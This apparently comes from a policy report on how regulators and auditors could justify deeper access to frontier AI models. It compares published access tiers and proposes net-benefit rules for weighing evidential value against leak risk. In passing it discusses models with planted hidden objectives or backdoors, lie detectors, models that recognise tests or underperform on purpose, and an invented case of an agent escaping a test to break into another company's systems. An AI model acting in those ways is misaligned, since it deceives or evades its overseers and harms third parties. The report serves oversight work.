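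The requester should define what counts as failure before testing starts. Otherwise the requester can call every reassuring result inconclusive, and the developer can answer every failed test by proposing another one. It also helps to try the method on models with known faults, like those of Sheshadri and colleagues. If an auditor's prompts find nothing in the developer's model, that result is meaningful evidence only if the same prompts find the planted objective in most of these test models.

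This rule would usefully limit regulators, who can always say that outside testing has not ruled out hidden behaviour. They would have to show that outside tests miss a fault like the one they suspect, and that the access they want finds it more often. A method that, like the lie detectors, worked only on the faults it was trained to find would not meet this standard for a different fault. The trial should include models trained in several ways, because the tools' average success rate in *AuditBench* ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how researchers had trained the models to hide their behaviour.

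A developer that proposes a substitute should have to pass the same trial. If it offers a summary of its own lie detection results instead of activations, for example, it could show that auditors with only the summary identify the models with planted faults about as well as auditors with the activations. The developer already has the models and the tools, so this should not take long.

Following the rule costs money because somebody has to build the models with planted faults, and some independent auditors may not be able to afford that. A public institute could maintain a shared set of these models for common questions, which would also make results easier to compare. For an unusual question, the requester may have to rely on a detailed explanation from an expert.

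### When to skip the milder step

A requester should not have to try a less intrusive kind of access first when that access can't answer its question. For example, an auditor who receives only yes-or-no answers can't tell whether they came from the right inputs, even after thousands more queries. The requester should be able to explain this and move on to the next kind of access.

An auditor should also not have to repeat a test that another auditor has tried on the same model without success. A failure on a different model is weaker evidence, given how much the lie detection scores varied.

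Trying less intrusive access first sometimes does damage, because it reveals the requester's questions to the developer, who could train the next version of the model on them. In such cases, the requester could ask to keep the questions secret or go directly to a kind of access that does not reveal them.

An alternative can also take too long to be a real option. Yanping Chen spent more than three years looking for her leaker elsewhere before she turned to the reporter, but an AI developer may release its next major model in less than four months. If the milder test would finish after the decision it was meant to inform, the requester should be allowed to skip it. In the meantime, the developer should have to preserve the model version and the relevant logs, which takes some storage but discloses nothing.

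But a requester should not be able to cite delay caused by its own inefficient testing. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses each batch of queries to reduce the remaining uncertainty about a fairness gap. On a hate speech classifier with a planted bias, the method needed 144 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02, while ordinary sampling across groups needed 5,956. On a commercial model that guessed people's occupations from their biographies, it needed 340 queries instead of 1,748.

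The advantage was smaller when the auditor could accept a larger error. On the biographies, reaching an error of 0.05 took 148 queries instead of 212. The method also requires the auditor to know the correct answers and which group each person belongs to. Still, a requester who says that outside testing would take too many queries should first show that it has chosen its queries well.

### Samples and staged requests

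A small sample can show whether deeper access would help before the developer discloses much. For example, a regulator might ask for the activations from one hidden layer for 100 replies it chooses at random. If a detector that uses these activations finds known lies much better than one that uses only the text, the regulator has evidence for a larger request. If the activations add nothing, the request should probably end there. Sampling eases the circular problem of needing access to prove the need for access, although the regulator must still be entitled to the sample.

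The developer should not choose the sample, since it could select the replies least likely to cause trouble. Random samples, however, often miss rare behaviour. If auditors find no lies in 3,000 randomly chosen replies, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. A model that gives a million replies a day could still be telling almost a thousand lies a day. A random sample might also contain no conversations with the people a model treats differently. To detect such behaviour, auditors need to choose cases deliberately.

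In a staged request, the two sides agree in advance on a series of steps, and on the result that would justify moving from one to the next. For a regulator that suspects evaluation awareness, the steps might be:

1. Compare the developer's test results with a sample of its usage logs.
2. Run more realistic tests, and check whether the model can tell them from real use.
3. Read and edit the model's reasoning during the tests.
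4. Examine one layer of activations for a sample of test and real conversations.
5. Examine more layers or steer the model, on the developer's computers.

Each step needs a deadline, and missing it without a good reason should move the request to the next step, much as in the tax software rule. Five steps of three weeks each would take 105 days, nearly the whole gap between major releases. The regulator could save time by running the first two steps together, since both use the same logs, and by having the developer prepare the activations during the earlier tests.

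The regulator may reach the last step and still not know whether the model behaves differently outside tests. Unless it has a further analysis that would work only on its own computers, it should not take a copy of the weights. It should report that the question remains open so that whoever decides on the model's release can account for that uncertainty.

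## Choosing a tier of access: the published proposals compared

Once a requester has shown that it cannot answer its question with more limited access, someone must decide how much more access the developer has to give, for how long, and with what supporting information. Bargaining over every item would take weeks, so several groups have proposed access tiers, which combine these choices into a few standard packages. Most schemes assume that the developer has agreed to cooperate, so they are clearer about what an auditor could receive than about what happens when a developer refuses.

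### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union already has a standard for outside evaluators, though it is vague. Developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the AI Act by signing and following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. A developer can skip this only if it has already proved the model comparably safe or cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

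The Code also requires that evaluators get adequate access. The Future of Life Institute's examples include the model's activations, logits, written reasoning and gradients, which show how a small change inside the model would change its output. Apollo Research describes the same part of the Code more narrowly, as giving activations, gradients and logits to a developer's in-house evaluators "as appropriate". An outside evaluator can argue for access to activations much more easily on the broader reading, but neither reading creates an automatic right to it.

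Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, explain that the Code defines appropriate access by three standards:

- "best practice", meaning the methods that developers generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks
- "the state of the art", meaning the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice
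- "more innovative" methods, which go further still

Even state-of-the-art access does not guarantee compliance. The Code is more precise about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week.

The preamble to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on the most advanced models, also sets a rough default. Developers will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. A developer who wants to offer less will find that condition hard to meet. But the word "often" weakens the default, and the preamble covers safety measures in general, not just access for evaluators.

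### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues separate three things that a developer can give an evaluator: access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. They combine these into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the one below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release; saved versions from training; versions without safety training; written reasoning; safety filters on or off | System prompt; topics included in and excluded from the training data; how the safeguards work and perform; brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
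| AL2 | Extra training on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model picks words; word probabilities; the filters' responses | Tool configurations and settings; a detailed account of how the developer ran its tests | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | All activations, gradients and logits; extra training towards a goal that the evaluator defines; the filters themselves | A detailed breakdown of the training data and how the developer prepared it; full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | A step-change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results |

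The proposal matches AL1 to the Code's best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods, so it treats AL1 as the minimum for a signatory. The preamble suggests a higher starting point. If developers will often need the state of the art, AL2 should be the usual level, and AL1 should be for models whose systemic risk the developer can rule out with less effort.

The scheme's best feature is treating time and information as parts of access. An evaluator with all the activations but only three days could do very little with them. Charnock and colleagues add that one kind of access usually cannot replace another. An evaluator who can only send queries will struggle to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, even with the full training data. There are partial exceptions, such as word probabilities, which give steadier results from fewer queries and so can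 partly make up for having less time.

Combining the three into levels loses some of this precision. An evaluator who suspects that a model recognises tests may want its activations, but these first become available at AL3, which also includes full test transcripts and details of the training data that the evaluator may not need. Charnock and colleagues anticipate this and allow levels to be mixed, but the company chooses the mix. They think AL2 is clearly achievable today because it adds little security risk beyond what existing safeguards can handle.

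The levels will also go out of date. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no leading developer that had told outside evaluators more about its training data than AL1 requires. By November OpenAI had listed source code and training data among the things its embedded assessors might see. If the state of the art is defined by what leading companies do, it may already be moving towards AL3. Defining it that way also gives developers a reason not to be the first to grant generous access, since that access could become the standard for later models.

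### What each kind of access puts at risk

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has tried to turn AL1 to AL3 into a shared vocabulary. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and was produced with support from Google. It divides access into seven types, including querying a model, reading its internals, changing them, and seeing its training and evaluation data. It then rates how much each type adds to risks such as model theft, tampering and bypassed safeguards, and suggests technical, procedural and contractual protections.

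Hurel and colleagues rate the power to change a model's internals as the riskiest type of access overall, and ordinary queries and evaluation data as the least risky, though they find some risk in every type. They base these ratings on expert judgement and published incidents, and call them indicative. The ratings are a reasonable checklist for assessing a developer's claim of harm but weak evidence of how likely that harm is.

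The proposals have already begun to define the same access levels differently. Charnock and colleagues include a model's written reasoning in AL1, while Hurel and colleagues place the raw version in AL2. Hurel and colleagues also include selected activations in AL2, which the original list for that level omits, and let the evaluator read the weights at AL3. A contract or an order should therefore list the actual items, because promising only "AL2 access" could start a new dispute.

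Hurel and colleagues considered only independent evaluators who have access under a contract or similar agreement, and excluded regulators. Some of the protections they propose would need to change for a regulator. For example, they recommend logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing their queries, whereas the European Commission may require a developer to turn off logs that would reveal what its officials are testing.

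### Levels of confidence

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which also date from January 2026, grade how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. The level depends on access, but also on the length of the audit and the methods used. The AALs cover the whole company, including its security and how it makes decisions about safety.

- At AAL-1, an auditor spends a few weeks on one system, with black-box access and a limited amount of internal information. It takes most of the company's statements on trust, so it can find obvious dangers but not deliberate concealment.
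- At AAL-2, the work takes months. The auditor gets grey-box access, samples of logs, records of computing power and interviews with staff. It repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one in use.
- At AAL-3, the audit lasts for years, with white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any area of concern.
- At AAL-4, the auditors assume that the company may be actively deceiving them. They use tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice, and several independent teams verify the results.

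The designers recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year.

Under this scheme, white-box access for three weeks would not produce an AAL-3 conclusion. This is a useful warning for regulators, who might otherwise assume that access to the weights would quickly give them certainty. The scheme also discourages developers from withholding their logs, since those that do cannot get the higher grade, but only if a customer, insurer or regulator insists on that grade.

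### Tiers for people

Internal auditors work for the company they examine and report to its board. Gomez and colleagues sort them into two tiers by job. Generalist auditors can read policies, governance documents, and staff and finance records through the company's normal systems. Technical evaluators can see weights, dangerous-capability tests, logs of attempts to break the model, and forensic records of security incidents. They work in clean rooms, where there is no outside network connection and no one can export data.

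This approach is worth copying for outside requesters. A regulator's lawyer reviewing board minutes does not need the weights, and an engineer examining the weights may not need staff records. An order could name who may see each item, so that fewer people could leak it.

More technically detailed information is also more sensitive. Gomez and colleagues recommend ordinary corporate access for organisation charts and board minutes, confidentiality agreements for written procedures, supervised access for incident records and internal communications, and clean rooms for technical material. Less sensitive information can sometimes be enough. METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether extra training could make its gpt-oss-120b model dangerous, and based its recommendations only on documents describing the method.

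Under professional standards, internal auditors should have unrestricted access to whatever they need. If a company still withholds technical material, Gomez and colleagues want the auditor to give only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusion. An outside auditor could do the same, but it has no similar expectation of access.

### Evaluators inside the company

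Embedded evaluators do not fit easily into levels of access because they discover much of what they need after they arrive. Leicht, in *send them in*, proposes that the US government send independent evaluators into AI companies to investigate incidents, with a few staying permanently to read internal messages, check logs and ask to speak to executives. Leicht argues that many of the worst risks come from decisions made long before a release, so tests of a finished model would reveal them too late.

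Leicht prefers independent organisations to officials, partly because the government lacks the expertise and partly because permanent officials inside private companies would be too intrusive. Leicht concedes that the risk of evaluators growing too friendly with their hosts is an open problem. The proposal has no legal test for access. Instead, the White House would call a chief executive, and the company would probably comply for fear of something worse. Leicht would prefer legislation but doubts that Congress will act in time.

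This would be quick, and it would partly solve the circular problem of having to justify a request for something the evaluator hasn't seen. But an evaluator who depends on a telephone call for access can also lose access through a telephone call, and the developer would have no clear way to object to an unreasonable demand.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *we need 3rd party training run assessments*, suggests a narrower arrangement. An independent evaluator would examine sensitive records of how a developer trained a model and publish only its conclusion, for example that no saved version of the model was gaming its training to pursue a harmful goal. Readers would have to trust the evaluator because they could not check the evidence themselves.

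Industry practice leaves more discretion to the developer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the leading developers in this industry body, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", so a developer that considers an assessment inappropriate need not commission one.

### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | What it grades | What the tiers open | Who chooses | What justifies more access | Can the developer refuse? |
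|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | How advanced the access is | Activations and gradients are examples; evaluation results and training data where appropriate | The signatory, which reports to the AI Office | Greater systemic risk; a rising state of the art | It must give appropriate access, but the meaning is open to dispute |
| AL1 to AL3 | Model access, information and time | Outline of training data at AL1, detailed breakdown at AL3; statements about evaluations at AL1, full reports at AL3; activations at AL3 | The developer | A jump in capabilities; a release that depends on the results | Yes, subject to the Code |
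| RUSI framework | Access, and the security risk of each type | Evaluation results at AL2; weights and full training data at AL3 | The developer and evaluator, by contract | The purpose of the evaluation | Yes |
| AAL-1 to AAL-4 | Confidence in the audit's conclusions | Company documents and logs at AAL-2; white-box access at AAL-3; inspection of weights and training data at AAL-4 | Left open, with recommended minimums | Greater risk, or a greater incentive to cheat | Yes, but the auditor may draw an adverse inference |
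| Tiers for internal auditors | The auditor's role | Governance records for generalists; weights and evaluations for technical staff | The company, through its audit function | An audit that needs technical evidence | In practice, at the cost of limited assurance |
| Leicht's embedded evaluators | Nothing; access is broad from the start | Messages, logs and staff; no separate rule for weights | The White House, through informal pressure | An incident or official concern | Legally yes, at some political risk |

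None of the proposals' highest tiers requires a developer to let an evaluator take away a copy of the weights. The proposals that mention access to weights mostly describe inspection under the developer's control. A regulator who wants a copy is therefore asking for more than any of them recommends, which is a good reason to set the standard of proof very high.

### What happens when they disagree

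The schemes contain parts of a rule for contested requests, but none has a complete one. Under the AAL proposal, independent mediators would settle disputes quickly. If a company refused access without adequate justification, the auditor would draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors sometimes do. The proposal does not define adequate justification or specify which side must prove it.

Apollo Research comes closer with its parity rule, under which a developer must justify giving outside evaluators less access than its own evaluators had. It also proposes that evaluators get activations by default whenever someone can reasonably suspect evaluation awareness or deliberate underperformance, even if the model rarely mentions being tested. But Apollo also wants evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness is always present. This trigger would then apply to every evaluation of a leading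 model, so it would be a general entitlement and wouldn't help anyone choose between requests.

The preamble to the Code's European Commission chapter recognises a more efficient alternative as an advance in the state of the art if a developer can demonstrate that it provides equal or better safety. A developer could use this to propose a substitute for activations, much as Bridgestone proposed tests on a finished tyre. Unlike in the tyre cases, the burden is on the developer to show that the substitute works.

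A privilege test would combine these elements into a procedure. Suppose an evaluator asks for a sample of activations and the developer offers word probabilities instead. Under the access levels, the developer can simply choose AL2. Under the AALs, the auditor can complain, ask for mediation or lower its confidence. Under a privilege test, the evaluator would have to explain why word probabilities cannot answer its question, the developer would have to show what harm the sample could do, and a third party would decide.

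The test would also restrain requesters. Most of the schemes base greater access on how capable or dangerous a model is, whereas a court asks what the evidence would prove. A requester who wants to know whether a very dangerous model treats two groups of job applicants differently may need only extra queries. Access to activations may be justified even after a minor update, if the new version has suddenly begun to do better in tests than in real use. A jump in capabilities is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that a particular file would help.

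### Why one ladder is not enough

The hardest problem for any set of tiers is that sensitivity and usefulness do not rise together. The clearest case is training data, which Hurel and colleagues rate as a high risk for reconstruction, in which a rival learns enough about a developer's methods to build a similar model. They rate reading a model's internals as a medium risk for reconstruction but a high risk for theft. Their table combines weights with activations, so it probably overstates the danger of a small sample of activations, which nobody could use to run the model.

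The most useful kind of access depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. To detect lies, an auditor may learn much more from one layer of activations than from a huge archive of web pages. But Policy Gradients' *conflict of interest* resembles the hidden-objective exercise, in which the successful auditors had the training data as well as the weights. A single ranking that placed training data either above or below activations would be wrong for one of these audits.

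Extra training causes a similar problem because it appears at AL2, a level below full access to activations, even though Hurel and colleagues consider changing a model riskier than reading it. The lower placement may still be sensible, since an evaluator can train a separate copy on the developer's computers and the developer can delete the copy afterwards. The risk is much greater if someone can alter the version that customers use. The conditions of access may therefore matter more than the type of access.

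Evaluation data can vary in sensitivity from page to page. Hurel and colleagues give it one of the lowest overall ratings, but Charnock and colleagues warn that full transcripts could reveal information about specific pathogens or weaknesses in safeguards. A regulator could reasonably receive a table of scores on request but have to justify reading the transcripts behind it.

A better approach is to set the model access, information, time and place of work separately. An auditor who suspects that a model was trained on copyrighted books might need only ordinary queries and a way to search the training data. An auditor checking whether a model recognizes tests without saying so might need activations from one layer and usage logs, but no information about the training data's sources. The published levels would still be a quick way to describe each part of the request.

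### Matching access to what the requester must show

The next table is this report's own combination of the court tests and the published tiers. No court, regulator or company has adopted it. It applies the rising scale of justification to different kinds of material, and the requester can start at the row that covers the item it needs.

| Access | Nearest published tier | What the requester must show | What would defeat the request |
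|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries, standard documents and an inventory of models, evaluations and records | AL1, AAL-1 | A stated purpose within its remit | The item has nothing to do with that purpose |
| Versions without safeguards, written reasoning, internal evaluation results | AL1 to AL3, depending on detail | Relevance to a named question, and a safe way to handle dangerous passages | The question does not depend on this material |
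| Word probabilities, extra training, a sample of activations or specified source code, on the developer's computers | AL2, or AL3 for activations on the original scheme | Written reasons: which question remains open, and why milder access would not settle it | A milder method finds the same fault in a fair trial |
| Searches of the training data, on the developer's computers | Between AL1 and AL3 | Relevance, and the topics, works or records to look for | Existing records already give a reliable answer |
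| Whole datasets and the methods used to filter them | AL3 | Necessity: searches and samples have failed, or could not answer the question | A search, sample or description would be enough |
| All activations, or direct work with the weights, on the developer's computers | AL3, AAL-3, technical internal auditors | Necessity: narrower access has failed, or could not answer the question | A smaller sample or fewer layers would be enough |
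| A copy of the weights to take away | None | Strict necessity: work on the developer's computers has failed or cannot give a reliable answer, and a copy would | The developer can remove the obstacle |

Showing necessity would not be enough to get the access in the last three rows, because someone would still have to weigh the remaining harm. A regulator with supervisory powers could use the access in the first two rows as freely as a bank examiner. An independent auditor might have to explain its need in writing from the second row onwards.

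The length of access needs its own justification. The Code's 20 business days would be a sensible starting point for a full evaluation. An auditor who wants longer could submit a test plan, and a developer who offers less could explain which of the planned tests the auditor can drop. Time the developer spends setting up the computers should not count against the auditor.

An embedded evaluator would need a slightly different procedure, since it cannot write a separate request for every message it reads. It could justify its general presence once, by stating its purpose and the systems it needs to see, and then read ordinary internal records without further justification. If it found a reason to examine whole datasets or work directly with the weights, it would have to make the showing in the relevant row. By then it would know what the company holds and could name the item it wants.

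## Weighing need against harm, with worked examples

A requester who needs a developer's activations or weights may still not get them if disclosure would do too much harm. Judges in trade secret cases weigh need against harm as the last step, but they rarely explain how. Cen and colleagues have proposed a test that includes a formula for weighing the two. They wrote it for judges in pretrial disputes over AI, and no court has approved extending it to regulators.

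### The three-part test

In Step 1, the judge compares how much each side has of the seven things that developers usually control, from the model and its data to expertise and computing power. The test ends there if either of these is true:

1. The requester should be able to prove its claim with the access it already has.
2. The requester could not prove its claim even with as much access as the developer.

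The first condition is a test of necessity and the second is a test of relevance. Under the second, a developer does not have to disclose material that would not resolve any issue, but the judge must estimate what the evidence could prove without having seen it.

In Step 2, the judge works out the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the cause of action, which are the facts a claimant must prove to win. For a job applicant who says that a screening tool rejects too many people from her group, this might be queries to the tool, the employer's instructions to it and an anonymised sample of applications. This minimum is the baseline. The request passes if:

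benefit of the request ÷ risk of the request ≥ benefit of the baseline ÷ risk of the baseline

The risk is the developer's possible loss, adjusted for its likelihood. A request for the baseline always passes because the two sides are then equal.

A judge could apply the formula without putting a price on either the evidence or the secret. The judge would only need to decide whether the request, compared with the baseline, multiplies usefulness by at least as much as it multiplies risk.

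In Step 3, the developer can propose an alternative, such as a different combination of material, a sandbox, staged disclosure, or even an adverse inference in place of access. The alternative must be functionally equivalent for what the requester wants to prove, and its ratio of benefit to risk must be at least as high as the request's.

Cen and colleagues deliberately leave out a final step in which confidentiality could override everything else. They think negotiations over access stall because developers can use confidentiality as an exception so vague that it defeats the rule. They instead protect confidentiality by requiring necessity in Step 1, counting the risk in Step 2 and allowing substitutes in Step 3.

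This is a reasonable answer to developers who label everything secret, but the baseline passes Step 2 however dangerous it is. If the least access that could prove a claim were a copy of the weights, that access would pass without any weighing of need against harm, and the developer's only recourse would be to find an equivalent substitute.

### The publisher example

Cen and colleagues illustrate the test with a publisher that has saved several outputs in which a language model reproduced large parts of the publisher's paywalled articles. The developer denies that the model copied them and says it only predicted likely words from similar reporting and familiar journalistic phrases.

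The publisher passes Step 1 because it has the articles and the outputs, while the developer has nearly everything else that could show where the outputs came from. The Step 2 baseline is query access to all the relevant models, so that the publisher can systematically try to reproduce its articles, including ones it did not mention in its original claim.

The publisher may prefer to search the training data. Cen and colleagues think this request could pass, because a search reveals little about a collection equivalent to a billion books, though a developer might still prove that it poses a serious risk to its business. A request for a copy of the whole collection, or of the weights, would probably fail. A separate request for user logs with identifying details removed might pass, since the logs could show how widely the copied text had spread or whether it had replaced visits to the publisher.

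In the example for Step 3, the publisher wants to compare models released before and after an article appeared. If only the later models can reproduce the article, and the models are of similar size, ordinary prediction is a poor explanation. The developer answers that it has retired the older models and that running them again would be very expensive. It offers instead to search the training data for the publisher's web addresses and word sequences. The judge should accept the offer only if it meets both conditions for a substitute.

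A judge might also ask why the older models are so hard to run. The Sedona Conference's *Proportionality in Electronic Discovery* (2010), a set of principles for lawyers and judges, counts a burden against a party whose own action or inaction caused it. If the developer retired a model after the publisher sued, the judge should give less weight to the cost of restoring it.

### What counts as a benefit

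The example contains no numbers, and its reasoning does not quite match how Cen and colleagues define benefit elsewhere. They measure it by what the requester would have to spend to emulate the access. An earlier draft defined it as the money the requester saves, and noted that replicating large models and datasets could cost tens or even hundreds of millions. The published version allows any consistent unit.

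The cost of reproducing something can differ greatly from its value as evidence. Model weights are enormously expensive to reproduce, but ordinary queries can settle a question about hiring scores without them. An internal email might take a minute to write, but no outsider can recreate it at any price. If the developer would lose about as much from a leak of the weights as it would cost to rebuild them, the ratio of rebuilding cost to expected harm is one divided by the chance of a leak. At a 2% chance, the ratio is 50, whether or not the weights would help to prove anything.

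Cen and colleagues leave out the chance of proving the claim because, they argue, nobody can determine it before the lawsuit decides it, and Step 3 would narrow any request whose benefit the judge had overestimated anyway. But instead of predicting who will win, the judge only needs to estimate how much the access would improve the chance of reaching the right answer, whichever side that favours.

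Courts already make rough estimates of this kind. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a discrimination case that Cen and colleagues cite as a model, the emails were on backup tapes that were expensive to restore. Before ordering a large-scale restoration, the judge had some of the material sampled to see how useful the rest was likely to be, and then made the employee pay part of the cost. In their second example, about the rejected job applicant, Cen and colleagues compare the "added evidentiary value" of a broader request with its added cost or risk. That is the better measure, and Step 2 should use it throughout.

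### Why a ratio can reject the better option

Measuring benefit differently would not fix the problem with comparing ratios. Suppose the baseline has a benefit of 10 and a risk of 1, while the requested access has a benefit of 100 and a risk of 20, all in the same unit. The request fails because its ratio of benefit to risk is only 5, while the baseline's is 10. Yet the request's net benefit is 80, compared with 9 for the baseline.

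A very safe baseline makes this worse. If its risk falls from 1 to 0.1, its ratio of benefit to risk rises to 100, and a request with a benefit of 100 and a risk of 2 fails because its ratio is only 50. Query access to a model already on sale adds almost no risk, since customers have it too. A developer could therefore defeat nearly any request for deeper access by pointing out how little risk query access adds.

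The ratio also depends on whether the judge counts a saving as added benefit or reduced risk. Suppose the auditor in the first example would find a security flaw, and fixing it would save the developer 15. If the judge adds this to the benefit, the ratio is 115 to 20, or 5.75, and the request still fails. If the judge subtracts it from the risk, the ratio is 100 to 5, or 20, and the request passes, even though the net benefit is 95 in both cases.

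The UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), warns of the same ambiguity. It also advises officials not to reject a proposal merely because its ratio of benefits to costs is below some threshold, since it may have large benefits that nobody can price.

Finally, Cen and colleagues count only the risk to the developer. If thieves used stolen weights to attack a hospital, the formula would include only the part of the hospital's losses that the developer had to pay.

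### A net-benefit rule

The alternative is to subtract the harm from the benefit. *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence* (Posner, 1999) models the search for evidence this way. It multiplies the chance that the court decides correctly by what is at stake, then subtracts the cost of the search. Each additional piece of evidence usually helps less than the one before, so the search should stop when the next piece would cost as much as it adds.

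For access to a model, the main cost is the risk of a leak, which gives this rule:

net benefit = (improvement in the chance of a correct finding × cost of an error) − (added chance of a leak × loss from a leak)

The loss should include harm to users and the public as well as to the developer. The harm from an error is what results from a wrong finding, such as leaving a dangerous model on sale or withdrawing a safe one. These two mistakes can do very different amounts of harm, so a single figure for both is a simplification. The calculation could also subtract staff time and computing power where they are large.

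The decision-maker should calculate the net benefit of each access option and choose the option with the highest, because a request with a positive net benefit may still do worse than a milder form of access. This makes the search for alternatives part of the calculation, whereas Cen and colleagues leave it to the developer in Step 3.

The main disadvantage of the net benefit rule is that it requires measuring benefits and harms in the same unit. A judge can use the ratio by saying that activations are twice as useful as queries and five times as risky, but to use net benefit, the judge has to say how bad a wrong finding is compared with a leak.

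### What replaces the cause of action

A regulator often has no claim to prove, so Step 2 needs a different baseline. The closest equivalent to a claim is a finding the law requires the regulator to make. If the European Commission wants to know whether a developer assessed the risk of deception adequately, the baseline would be the least access that could let it find out, probably access to the developer's records of its own tests.

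A baseline tied to a statutory duty works best when the statute states the duty in some detail, but even a detailed statute may not cover the incident. Goyal and colleagues note that the break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger California's reporting requirement, because the state defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a baseline tied to that requirement would have given investigators nothing.

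A broad power creates the opposite difficulty. A mandate to investigate systemic risk has no elements to reproduce, so the regulator writes its own question. A question as wide as "Could this model cause serious harm?" would justify a huge baseline, which would pass the formula automatically. A narrow question is therefore even more important here, and someone outside the investigation should approve its wording.

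A regulator's request for the weights should not succeed automatically, even if no less intrusive access would answer its question. A litigant can argue that a right to sue is worthless without some access to evidence, but a regulator that can't reach a finding safely may still be able to restrict the model or report that the question is open.

The net-benefit rule requires a decision that the finding will inform, though not a baseline. Without such a decision, nobody can estimate how much harm an error would do. Routine supervision often has no decision to inform, which is a good reason to apply the rule only to the more dangerous kinds of access, not to ordinary documents and queries.

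### Three invented cases

The figures below are invented, and dollar amounts are in millions. "Expected loss" is the chance of a leak multiplied by the loss it would cause. The ratio is the cost of emulating the access divided by the expected loss. Both rules use the same expected loss, although Cen and colleagues would count only the developer's share.

| Case and access | Chance of a correct finding | Cost of an error | Expected loss | Net benefit | Cost to emulate | Ratio |
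|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias: more queries (baseline) | 60% to 90% | 20 | 0.01 | 5.99 | 1 | 100 |
| Bias: queries and activations | 60% to 91% | 20 | 0.51 | 5.69 | 5 | 9.8 |
| Deception: more replies (baseline) | 70% to 75% | 500 | 0.1 | 24.9 | 2 | 20 |
| Deception: replies and a sample of activations, on the developer's computers | 70% to 85% | 500 | 1 | 74 | 200 | 200 |
| Deception: a copy of the weights | 70% to 86% | 500 | 100 | −20 | 200 | 2 |
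| Incident: logs (baseline) | 30% to 70% | 300 | 2 | 118 | 6 | 3 |
| Incident: logs and internal evaluations | 30% to 80% | 300 | 12 | 138 | 10 | 0.8 |

**A bias complaint.** A regulator receives complaints that a hiring model scores older applicants too low. It asks to run more queries on the model and to see its activations. The queries are very useful and nearly harmless. Seeing the activations as well would raise the chance of a correct finding by only one percentage point, worth $0.2 million, but would add $0.5 million of expected loss. Both rules allow the queries and refuse the activations.

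The answer under the net-benefit rule changes if activations would add more than 2.5 points, since 2.5% of $20 million is $0.5 million. That could happen if the developer were cheating. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that a platform can deceive auditors by giving them different answers from the ones regular users get. More queries would then mostly produce more misleading answers. The regulator should first try sending queries through ordinary customer accounts, which is cheaper and exposes no internals. If it still can't trust the answers, access to activations may be worth the risk.

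The ratio would not change, because evidence of cheating does not affect the resources needed to emulate activations. A judge could avoid this result by deciding that queries can no longer reproduce the complaint and adding activations to the baseline, but that decision would rely on evidential value after all.

**Suspected deception.** A regulator suspects that a model on sale lies to its users. More of the model's replies would slightly improve the regulator's chance of finding out, and a sample of activations from one layer would improve it much more. The regulator also wants a copy of the weights, which would add one more percentage point. The table assumes a 2% chance that the copy leaks and a $5 billion loss if it does.

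Both rules allow access to the activations and refuse the copy, but the ratio produces this result partly by luck. Nobody can produce this model's activations without the model, so emulating the small sample costs the same $200 million as emulating the full copy, and the two ratios differ only because the risks differ.

If the chance that the copy leaks is below 1.6%, its net benefit is positive, so a decision-maker who considered the copy without comparing it to the sample would approve it. But the copy is better than the sample only if the chance of a leak is below 0.12%, or about one in 830. At a 2% chance, better evidence could not make up the difference, because the copy would have to give the regulator a 105% chance of a correct finding to match the sample.

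Under the ratio, the copy passes a little sooner, at 0.2%. Between the two thresholds, a judge would have to correct the result at Step 3. The developer could offer the sample, which has a far better ratio, but a strict judge might say that an 85% chance is not functionally equivalent to 86%. A workable test would have to allow a slightly weaker substitute when it is much safer.

In one example of a serious incident, a developer's agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's systems. A regulator wants the logs of the agent's actions and the developer's earlier evaluations of similar agents. Misidentifying the cause would mean fixing the wrong fault and perhaps allowing a second break-in.

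Here the rules give different results for the evaluations. Adding them raises the chance of a correct finding by ten percentage points, worth $30 million, and increases the expected loss by $10 million, so the net-benefit rule allows them. The ratio rule excludes them because it values them at only $4 million, the assumed cost of running similar tests again. New tests might show what the agent can do, but they could not show what the developer knew before the incident, which is a large part of what an investigator would want to know.

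The table assumes a 3% chance that the logs and evaluations leak together, with a loss of $400 million. If the evaluations described attacks that other people could repeat, the loss might be much greater. If it exceeded about $1.07 billion, the regulator would do better with the logs alone. The developer could then offer the evaluations with the dangerous passages removed, which might preserve most of their value as evidence. Using the ratio would rule out the full set at a much lower loss, anything above about $110 million.

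### How far to trust the numbers

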